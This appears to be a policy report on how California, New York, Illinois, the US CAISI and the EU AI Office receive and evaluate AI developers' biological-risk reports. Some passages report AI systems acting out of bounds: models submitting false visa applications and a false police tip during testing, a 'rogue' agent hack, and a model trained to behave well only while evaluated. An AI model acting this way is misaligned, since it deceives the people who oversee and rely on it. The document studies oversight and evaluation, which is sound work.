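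In an emergency, Cal OES has strengths that a specialist AI office would lack. It runs a 24-hour warning center and coordinates local, state and federal help during disasters. The governor's budget gave it 1,914 posts. It also oversees the State Threat Assessment System, through which California analyzes terrorism and other security threats. If a developer named a user who seemed to be preparing an attack, Cal OES could quickly find investigators and emergency managers who knew how to respond. The system's analysts may also be able to check the user's name against intelligence.

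Cal OES has a separate reason to learn about AI risks. California's *Government Code section 11549.65* requires it to analyze, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to the state's critical infrastructure, including any that could lead to mass casualties, and to give the analysis to the governor. Officials could use what they learn from SB 53 filings in that work, as long as they respected the limits on access.

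Cal OES looks much better equipped to respond to a specific, urgent tip than to evaluate a claim about uplift. It could act within hours if someone told it that a danger was real, but it would probably need to borrow a biologist and a statistician to judge whether a danger is real. The law allows it to send an incident report to another state agency for this purpose, although a worrying trial result is unlikely to arrive as an incident report.

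### What has arrived so far

Cal OES's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the report's entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gave that due date and showed nothing filed yet.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. She also said it was well known that none of the companies' models had met the law's threshold for an incident report when the law passed. Lawmakers evidently did not expect many reports at first.

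The January report may not settle the matter, because a report of no incidents could mean either that nothing serious happened or that a developer failed to report something it should have. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

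The annual report also only has to cover critical safety incidents. Internal-use risk summaries will probably make up most of what developers send Cal OES, but the law doesn't require the agency to tell the public how many it has received, whether anyone read them, or whether any discussed biology.

The Hugging Face case suggests that California can respond to an AI incident even when its reporting law doesn't apply. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general opened an investigation and sued OpenAI in November. But a victim had noticed the break-in and both companies had described it publicly, while a biological finding inside a company would have no victim to expose it.

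Pressure to widen the law has grown since the summer. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the governor's office published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State officials consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, whose listed backgrounds are in technology, AI governance and public policy, not biology. Wider reporting could bring in dangerous test results that the current law misses, but it would also give the agency more reports to evaluate, which might make them harder to judge without more staff.

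### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so a biological test result that has harmed nobody is no more reportable in New York or Illinois than in California. New York's governor said the state's law, the RAISE Act, was based on California's SB 53, and CalMatters reported that lawmakers were expected to rewrite much of the act to match California's wording. The states differ more in where reports go and what officials may do with them.

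| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Main work of the receiving agency | Disasters and homeland security | Regulating financial companies | Disasters and homeland security |
| Known staffing for the task | Two posts proposed for 2026–27 | First full-time hire announced in 2026 | Not yet clear |
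| Express permission to pass on risk summaries | No | Yes | No |

Of the three states, only New York has created an office specifically for this work. Its staff won't also have to deal with floods and wildfires, and they belong to a regulator that is used to handling companies' confidential information. They can share the risk summaries, so they could ask a biologist in another agency about a worrying passage without waiting for an incident. New York's arrangement therefore looks the most promising, but the office is very new, and its first full-time hire cannot supply all the expertise that a biological report might need.

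New York's AI office, as part of a financial regulator, would also have to call another department to respond to an attack, whereas Cal OES has its own emergency managers and threat analysts. The 72-hour reporting deadline will give New York officials an earlier warning than those in California, but with less evidence to judge it by, because the company itself often won't yet understand what happened.

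Like California, Illinois has an emergency agency that also handles homeland security. The state's attorney general will receive incident reports too, so a second office may notice something the first missed, but each may assume the other is finding an expert.

Arnold and Llerena warn that information from the risk summaries is considerably less useful if it stays "locked away in a state agency in Illinois." They also doubt that states will often have the resources, expertise or political legitimacy to handle national-security matters, and expect the federal government to take the lead when serious ones arise.

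From January, a developer may have to report one critical safety incident to all three states, under the same definition and on nearly the same short form. Each office will then have to find its own biologist to evaluate the report, unless one of them shares what it learns.

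## Can the US Commerce Department evaluate what it receives?

The Commerce Department can test a model itself, which none of the three state offices is set up to do. Its testing office, CAISI, gets access to some models before release and has staff skilled at finding out what a model can do. CAISI could probably judge a claim about uplift better than Cal OES could, but it seems to depend on outsiders for much of the biology. Companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI's findings have lately had little visible effect on what happens to a model.

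The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports, including exports of certain pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. Under President Biden, developers were to send their reports to this bureau, but that plan has been abandoned. Only CAISI's testing remains. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, and is not a regulator.

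### The reports that would have gone to the export bureau

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to describe how they protected their models from theft and share their red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, those results had to include anything the company had learned about whether its model made it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

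In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it was training a model above the computing threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would send questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. SB 53's section on incident reporting gives Cal OES no comparable power to question companies.

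Some information did reach the government. The Biden White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had compelled developers to report safety test results, and the bureau ran a pilot survey later that year. The answers were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much biology they contained or whether anyone qualified to judge the biology read them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule.

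The bureau would have been poorly suited to evaluating this material, though not incapable of it. Its biological work depends heavily on lists. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts about 150 distinct items across the bureau's control list and the separate federal list of dangerous agents and toxins. An export officer can check whether a toxin is on a list, but judging uplift takes other skills. The bureau did hear from some specialists. *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe's (2026) account of SecureBio's work on AI, mentions a presentation to one of the bureau's advisory committees.

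The revocation also removed a lower threshold for biological models. The order set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations for most models, the figure SB 53 later adopted, but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* reports that Evo 2, a model that can design genomes, took 2.25×10^24 operations to train. That is more than 20 times the order's biological threshold but only about a fortieth of SB 53's, so Evo 2 is not a frontier model under SB 53. The order might not have covered Evo 2 either, because it applied to companies and the model's developers included a nonprofit institute and a university.

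### What developers give CAISI now

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and focused it more on national security. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the White House's preferred term for AI.

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Commerce announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. CAISI tests the companies' models before release for capabilities that could threaten national security. It can test versions with reduced or no safeguards, and it tests in classified environments.

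The classified setting is a change from 2025, when the administration gave CAISI the job of leading unclassified evaluations, according to Hopkins. Officials can presumably now compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which they could never have put into a company's own test. But outside scientists can no longer check how CAISI reached its conclusions.

These agreements are voluntary, and their terms are hard to inspect. Later in May, Commerce removed the section of its website about the three agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

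Even less is known about a second voluntary arrangement, a framework for testing advanced models that the White House finalized in August 2026 and in which CAISI has a role. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a framework for testing hacking capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that people did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. If the framework covers only hacking, any testing for biological danger depends on the separate company agreements.

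Neither arrangement is known to cover specialized biological tools. CAISI's known agreements are with companies that make general-purpose models, while tools like Evo 2 may come from universities and nonprofits. Hopkins says the difference matters because a chatbot mostly increases the number of people who could make a known pathogen, whereas some biological models might also make the worst possible pathogen worse. CSIS wants CAISI to test the most advanced of these tools. Hopkins thinks very few currently warrant testing, and suggests that CAISI identify them and then offer their developers help.

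### Testing a model instead of reading about it

Someone who reads a developer's summary is limited to the tests the developer chose. A careful reader of Reflection's report on Beam could see that its trial of novices was too small to support the company's conclusion, but couldn't do much more than object. A tester with access to the model could ask it new questions, perhaps about toxins if the company had asked mainly about viruses, and read every answer.

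A model may score badly on a biology test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer, and a jailbreak would undo only the refusals. Testing a version without safeguards also lets CAISI tell which is the cause. It can then attack the ordinary version to see how well the safeguards work.

An official who sees only a model's accuracy score won't learn how it handles risky questions, as a chemistry test from one of CAISI's partnerships shows. Scale AI wrote 600 questions on dual-use chemistry and put them to about 30 advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%. Scale's research lead was more surprised by how the models treated risk. Even when a model recognized that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected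 models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

If CAISI ran a test itself, it would also have the records and wouldn't have to ask the developer for them. The think tank IFP points out that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it failed because a question was faulty or succeeded only by brute force. SecureBio and RAND reinterpreted the Active Site trial after going back to its notebooks and transcripts. Evaluators must also try different software setups, since a model may do much better with the right tools.

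Testing doesn't replace everything a developer could report. Anthropic found the five cases it disclosed in September by watching how people used its models, and pre-release testing would not have revealed them. CAISI also can't measure uplift without recruiting people to use the model. Another trial like Active Site's would cost about an eighth of CAISI's annual funding, so CAISI will probably rely on faster, less conclusive tests.

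Hopkins warns that a hostile government could train a model to behave well during evaluations and cause harm after its release. This risk matters most for foreign models, which the administration has also asked CAISI to examine. An evaluator who found nothing alarming would need to say how much the model might have concealed.

### Who knows biology?

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to IFP. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. News reports that put the budget at $10 million leave out the loan.

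Neither IFP nor Transformer gives a headcount for CAISI, but the budget puts a rough upper limit on it. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. CAISI probably has fewer salaried staff than that, although people on loan from other agencies could add to the total. The staff have to cover hacking, chemistry, Chinese models and technical standards as well as biology. If a tenth of them were biologists, CAISI would have about four, who probably wouldn't include both a virologist and a toxin specialist.

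IFP estimates that even a center able to do little more than basic evaluations would need $26 million a year. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, so its estimate may be too high, but the administration seems to hold a similar view, since it asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

Transformer writes that CAISI's staff are widely considered some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. They would notice a badly designed uplift trial, but their reputation is for understanding AI, not biology. Hopkins urged the government to recruit experts in AI or biology who also know the other field, and warned against leaving biosecurity evaluations to generalists.

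CAISI's main way to borrow biologists from elsewhere in government is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Commerce set it up in November 2024 with the institute as chair. The founding members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. Together, these agencies employ many biologists and people with security clearances, and the national laboratories have long experience with weapons of mass destruction.

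IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for biological and other unconventional weapons jointly with Homeland Security or the Energy Department. That makes sense because a small office has no reason to duplicate a national laboratory. But the TRAINS taskforce can help with an urgent report only if its members will drop other work to read it. Nothing public shows how quickly TRAINS can supply a reader or whether it has ever done so for a biological case.

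CAISI also buys outside expertise. SecureBio won a CAISI contract for biological research and development in 2025 and briefed CAISI staff working on biology standards, according to Mueller and Donoughe. SecureBio developed a virology test that major developers cite when they release models, and it keeps several other benchmarks private.

SecureBio also works for the companies. In the same year, it licensed its evaluations to several leading developers, assessed their models before release and supplied material for making them safer. This doesn't mean that SecureBio would go easy on a client, but CAISI could end up checking a developer's claim with much the same tests the developer had used to make it, written by the same people. Both would then miss anything the tests failed to detect. Max Fenkell, who runs policy at Scale, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models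 learn the ones in wide circulation. Scale sells such tests, but his point is sound.

The chemistry benchmark is the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI and came about 20 months after the partnership was announced in February 2025. Fenkell said the government chose to start with chemistry. Scale could build similar tests in other fields, and biology would be an obvious candidate, but the company has announced no such plan.

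NIST has its own scientists. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency launched a program to test AI in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The program compares how well AI systems perform, not how dangerous they are, but the people running its genomics tests would be useful colleagues to consult.

The center published biological results in late 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. They appeared in two joint evaluations with its British counterpart, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other of OpenAI's o1, which also covered hacking and software development. The biological tests gave the models research problems to solve at a computer and did not compare people working with and without AI. The evaluations show that the center could organize biological testing before a model's release,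 at least with a partner. Both models are now about two years old, so the results do not measure what current models can do.

CAISI does much better than the state offices on the four questions at the end of the section on expertise. It has people who can read an uplift trial critically, it works in classified settings, and it has arrangements for finding a biologist. Its speed is harder to assess. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models within days of a government decision about the model in the summer of 2026, which suggests that it can move fast when it already has access. A disputed biological result that needed a specialist from a national laboratory might take much longer.

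### A respected office with little say

CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026)). Raman still held both jobs in November.

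In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. There can be good reasons to keep a biological evaluation secret, since a list of what a model knows about pathogens could help people who want to do harm. But CAISI could publish its methods and overall conclusions without the dangerous details, as it did in 2024. The three state offices would be likely readers, and an official in Sacramento with no virologist to consult could at least compare a company's claims with a federal assessment of the same model.

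CAISI also had only a small part in that summer's most important decisions about releasing models. Transformer reports that it had little involvement when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and when officials delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's model could do, but the outcome depended much more on a struggle among senior officials and business leaders whom the president listened to.

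Hacking was the main worry about Mythos, so the episode is imperfect evidence of how officials would treat a biological finding. They might listen more closely to scientists on a subject where they had fewer opinions. But as Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

Other evidence also suggests that CAISI has less effect than its reputation implies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published safety documents for these models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found little, its testers may have been looking for dangerous capabilities instead of flaws in safeguards, or its findings may have been classified and therefore left out of public documents.

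The companies seem to want a stronger CAISI. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support, according to ABC News. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements and called CAISI the right part of government to evaluate models. Companies have an interest in a federal tester that asks for cooperation and cannot punish them, so their praise doesn't prove CAISI is effective. But it does suggest they would keep giving CAISI models, which it badly needs because it has no legal powers.

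### What has changed since September

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said on October 12 that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official blamed the change on coordination problems with Commerce.

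By November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute inconvenient findings to please the tech industry. Others expect the arrangement to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The move could help with biology in particular. Kratsios's office leads federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so a worrying result about a model could quickly reach people who already work on a related safeguard. CAISI would also gain the closeness to decision-makers that it lacked in the summer. The critics' fear is harder to dismiss while CAISI publishes no assessments, because nobody outside government could tell if someone had softened one.

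The White House has also begun to demand reports from AI companies. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted false visa applications and a false police tip during testing, the president's new AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the task force called this "not optional" but did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident. The task force formally adopted its charter the following week, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer,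 2026).

CAISI's contribution so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), ten voluntary practices that it wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. One is to notify the government. The guidance is usefully broader than SB 53 because it counts incidents that affect nobody outside the company and has a separate category for near-misses.

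But its definition of an incident leaves out most biological dangers. It covers AI agents that take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's limits. An agent that ordered laboratory supplies on its own initiative might qualify. A case in which a scientist talked a model into helping with a dangerous virus would not, because the model would be following someone's instructions, and the guidance excludes actions directed by an adversary. A trial that found a fivefold uplift would not qualify either, because the model would have done what the testers asked.

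The task force's demand may be broader. According to Hoefer, the task force is also interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which could include jailbreaks of biological safeguards. If the final process covers such cases, companies would send their biological tips to a system designed at the Pentagon. CAISI has testers who could check whether the model's help was useful, but it would see those tips only if the process included it.

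## Can the EU AI Office evaluate what it receives?

The EU AI Office is supposed to receive the most detailed biological reports of any recipient, and it has hired outside specialists in CBRN risks. It could probably judge a claim about uplift much better than Cal OES, and unlike CAISI it can legally demand more information. But its safety unit has only about 40 people, whose known strength is cybersecurity. The incident-reporting requirement also doesn't mention Europe's health agencies or Europol. The incidents the office is publicly known to have taken up involved AI agents interfering with other organizations' computer systems, not biology.

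### What a Model Report must contain

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's full text, including the safety chapter that governs Model Reports. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk," which the AI Act presumes of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The chapter's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. The chapter may not cover specialized biological tools. Training Evo 2, a genome-design model, took less than a quarter of the AI Act's threshold, and the model may not count as general-purpose.

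Signatories must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For CBRN, they consider whether a model could make attacks or accidents significantly easier to cause or significantly worse. Unlike SB 53, the Code sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

The Model Report must include every test result that helps explain these risks. The developer must describe how its testers ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the model's scores compare with people's. It must also justify its judgment that the risk is acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that judgment would no longer hold. Smaller companies may give less detail.

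Developers must attach at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and send many more if the Office asks. A biologist could use them to check whether a model's advice would have worked. Five would have been far too few to reveal the pattern of bad advice in the Active Site trial, so the Office's right to ask for more is important.

California's officials get much less information than the AI Office, because the confidential summaries they receive cover only internal use. If a trial of a model found a fivefold uplift, Cal OES might never see the result. A signatory of the Code that released the model in Europe would have to give the result to the AI Office, which could then request transcripts. But if the company kept the model off the European market, it wouldn't have to send a Model Report.

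The Code also requires developers, in most cases, to have qualified outsiders test their models for each risk. These evaluators need significant expertise in the subject, so the Office may receive a specialist's opinion on the biology without having to find one itself. The developer picks the evaluator, though it must explain its choice.

Officials may have little time to use any of this before a release. A developer must provide the Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, but the Code doesn't require it to wait for anyone to read the report. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later. Until then, it need only send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes to the wider risk picture, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the Office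 sees its biology results.

Signatories may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. This exception could leave another gap in what the AI Office receives, because CAISI tests some American models in classified settings. If a company learned something alarming about weapons from those tests, US law might stop it from telling the Office.

Developers must revise a Model Report if new evidence suggests that their risk assessment was materially wrong. They must also update reports on their most capable models every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement is imminent. These rules should reduce reliance on outdated studies. For example, a company that had relied on a reassuring 2025 trial would have to reconsider its assessment if better evidence appeared.

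### Serious incident reports

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents whether or not they signed the Code. The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template follows the Code, under which the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm.

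| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed. A biological attack would usually fall into one of the last two rows. The Office could therefore wait longer to hear about an outbreak than about a hack, even though an infection may be spreading. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours.

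The threshold for reporting harm is much lower in Europe than in California. A single death is enough in Europe, so a developer would have to report the hypothetical poisoning of 20 people that SB 53 might not cover.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the nine kinds of information the template covers. Seven belong in the first report, including who was harmed, the chain of events, evidence of the model's involvement, and what the developer recommends the authorities do. An office without a biologist might rely heavily on that recommendation.

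A biologist would learn most from an eighth item, the root-cause analysis, which covers what the user typed, what the model answered and how any safeguards failed. But doctors might treat patients for months before it arrives, because the developer can send it later, in one of the updates due at least every four weeks or in a final report up to 60 days after resolving the incident.

Developers don't have to send the Office an incident report about someone who is still preparing an attack. Under the Code, they are expected to include "near misses" (events that could have become serious incidents) in incident reports only when these seem connected to an incident that did happen. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September would probably not count as serious incidents, because the company did not link them to any injury. If a case showed that safeguards were weaker than a developer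 had claimed, the developer might have to update its Model Report. The update would inform the Office of the weakness, but it would be a slow way to pass on an urgent tip.

### Who reads the filings

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff in six units. Pisonero Hernández reports a newer figure from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. A member of the European Parliament had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity."

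Other recent counts of the safety staff are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people in July. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times found about 40 in September and reported that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed for enforcement.

None of these counts includes a separate figure for staff who work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. If the unit divided 40 people equally among the Code's four main risks, ten would cover all four CBRN fields. The real number is probably smaller, given the unit's strength in cybersecurity. The Commission's page describes the whole Office's staff as technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists. Some of the technology specialists may know biology, but the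 Commission doesn't list it as a specialty.

The Commission lists one of the six units, "AI in Health and Life Science," separately from the safety unit and gives it no stated part in reviewing models. The unit probably exists to promote AI in medicine and research, since the health projects on the Office's page are about getting more people to use the technology. Its staff may still know enough biology to help a colleague understand a Model Report, or at least know whom to call.

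Critics have said for years that the Office is too small. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people from its opening that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months before the rules for advanced models took effect in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only around 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200. The Office reached its planned size roughly two years late.

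The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks more recently called for an increase from 36 people to 160 by 2030.

Limited funding and hiring rules make it harder for the Office to grow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million (about €114 million) that the UK's AI Security Institute had when it started. At least two people had left the Office for the British institute that year. The Code's drafters praised the Office's staff as exceptional but said that constant urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted the Commission to pay technical experts more, recruit them faster and seek them out directly,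 as Britain does.

In her reply to Parliament, the Commission's main public answer on capacity, Virkkunen gave the staff numbers and said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that contains the Office. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test models. According to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, it also planned to hire 53 more people to centralize enforcement and run a supervised testing program for companies, neither of which requires a biologist.

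Whether 40 people are too few depends on what they are supposed to do. Suppose ten companies each released two leading models a year and updated each Model Report once. The unit would receive 40 documents a year, or about one per person. The staff could manage to read that many, even if the documents were long, but rerunning the tests, investigating incidents and keeping up with four kinds of risk would be much harder. For biological reports, a few toxicologists and virologists would probably help more than another 40 generalists.

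### Biologists on contract

The Office has tried to buy the expertise it lacks. In July 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical help with monitoring advanced models (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). One of the six lots covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modeling. Among the subcontractors, Nemesys Insights provides knowledge of CBRN threats, GovAI works out how attacks might happen, and Equistamp builds tests.

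Over three years, the consortium will hold workshops with the Office to describe plausible routes to harm and set thresholds for concern, and then develop tests that match them. It will also red-team advanced models, assess how much they might help people who want to use CBRN weapons, and brief the Commission regularly on new models, safeguards and incidents.

Part of the consortium's job is to standardize how developers report CBRN risks, which they now measure against thresholds they choose themselves. If this work leads to a common format, a reader without a biology degree could compare two Model Reports and see if one company had skipped an important test.

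If the six lots were equal, the CBRN lot would get €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year, for six organizations to share. The Active Site trial alone cost slightly more than the full €1.5 million. The consortium can test models on a computer and review what companies send, but it could hardly afford a large laboratory trial of its own.

SecureBio also works for CAISI and several leading developers, so a developer, CAISI and the EU AI Office could all check the same model with tests that miss the same risks. They may all use SecureBio simply because few organizations can do the work.

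The Office would get the most from its contractors if they could read the confidential filings. The AI Act seems to allow this. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the duty of confidentiality in Article 78 extends to anyone involved in applying the law. But FAR.AI's announcement doesn't say whether the consortium may see Model Reports or incident reports, and most of the consortium's listed tasks, such as designing tests, don't require access to them. Developers might also object to showing their safeguards to an organization that works for their competitors. If the contractors can't see the filings, an official with a puzzling biology result would have to describe it to them in general terms, which might leave out important details.

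The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert doesn't require that anyone has been harmed, so it could cover the fivefold uplift that California's incident rules would miss. The Commission may then investigate the model but doesn't have to. The panel could notice a danger that the Office missed, provided some of its members know biology and have seen enough information to suspect a problem.

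The Commission can also borrow scientists from its own Joint Research Centre. The center runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which specializes in algorithms and takes part in the AI Board, where EU governments coordinate their work on the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre also employs scientists in other fields, including public health and nuclear security. These scientists already work for the Commission, so it should be easier to show them a confidential report.

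The Office therefore has several ways to find a biologist, but it is less clear how quickly one would respond. A three-year research contract suits a dispute over how to measure uplift, whereas a developer's urgent tip might need someone to read it the same day.

### From Brussels to health and police agencies

The AI Act (Article 55) requires developers to send incident reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate," to national competent authorities, but to no one else. National competent authorities are the regulators each country chooses to enforce the Act, and they may have no connection with hospitals, disease control or the police.

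By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named their single contact point for supervising the AI market to the Commission, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Body | What it could do with a biological warning | How a report could get there |
|---|---|---|
| National competent authorities | Alert other agencies in their country | Article 55 requires developers to report to them "as appropriate" |
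| HERA, the Commission's health emergency department | Prepare vaccines, treatments and supplies | Not in Article 55, but its officials and the AI Office's both work for the Commission |
| ECDC, the EU's disease control center | Assess an outbreak and advise national health authorities | Not in Article 55, though a separate health law links it to the Commission |
| Europol | Analyze information about terrorism and help national police forces cooperate | Not in Article 55, so someone would have to decide to contact it |

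The separate 2022 health law on serious cross-border threats gives the Commission, the ECDC and national health authorities a shared early warning system. They could use it if an outbreak began and someone suspected that an AI model had played a part. It would be less suitable for a worrying test result or a suspicious user, because alerts concern threats that have already emerged or are developing.

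Confidentiality rules shouldn't stop the Office from warning other agencies. Article 78 protects trade secrets and other sensitive information, but it doesn't affect officials' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. An official could therefore probably alert HERA lawfully, but Article 55 doesn't require this or set a deadline for it. The Office's best-documented link with a specialist EU agency is the cybersecurity support it gets from ENISA, which would be of little use in an outbreak.

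The Office would have even more trouble with a tip about a scientist who might be working on a weapon. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so national governments hold most of the intelligence needed to check the scientist's name or institution. The Office would have to find the right country, persuade its security service to look, and securely handle any information it received. If the scientist lived outside the EU, a member state might have to ask a foreign partner. A developer with an urgent tip would do better to call a national police force or security service first and tell the AI Office afterwards.

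### What the Office has done since August

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, only three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, which covers their duties to assess risks and report incidents. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

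The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. If a company left a dangerous biology result out of its Model Report, an employee could tell the Office directly.

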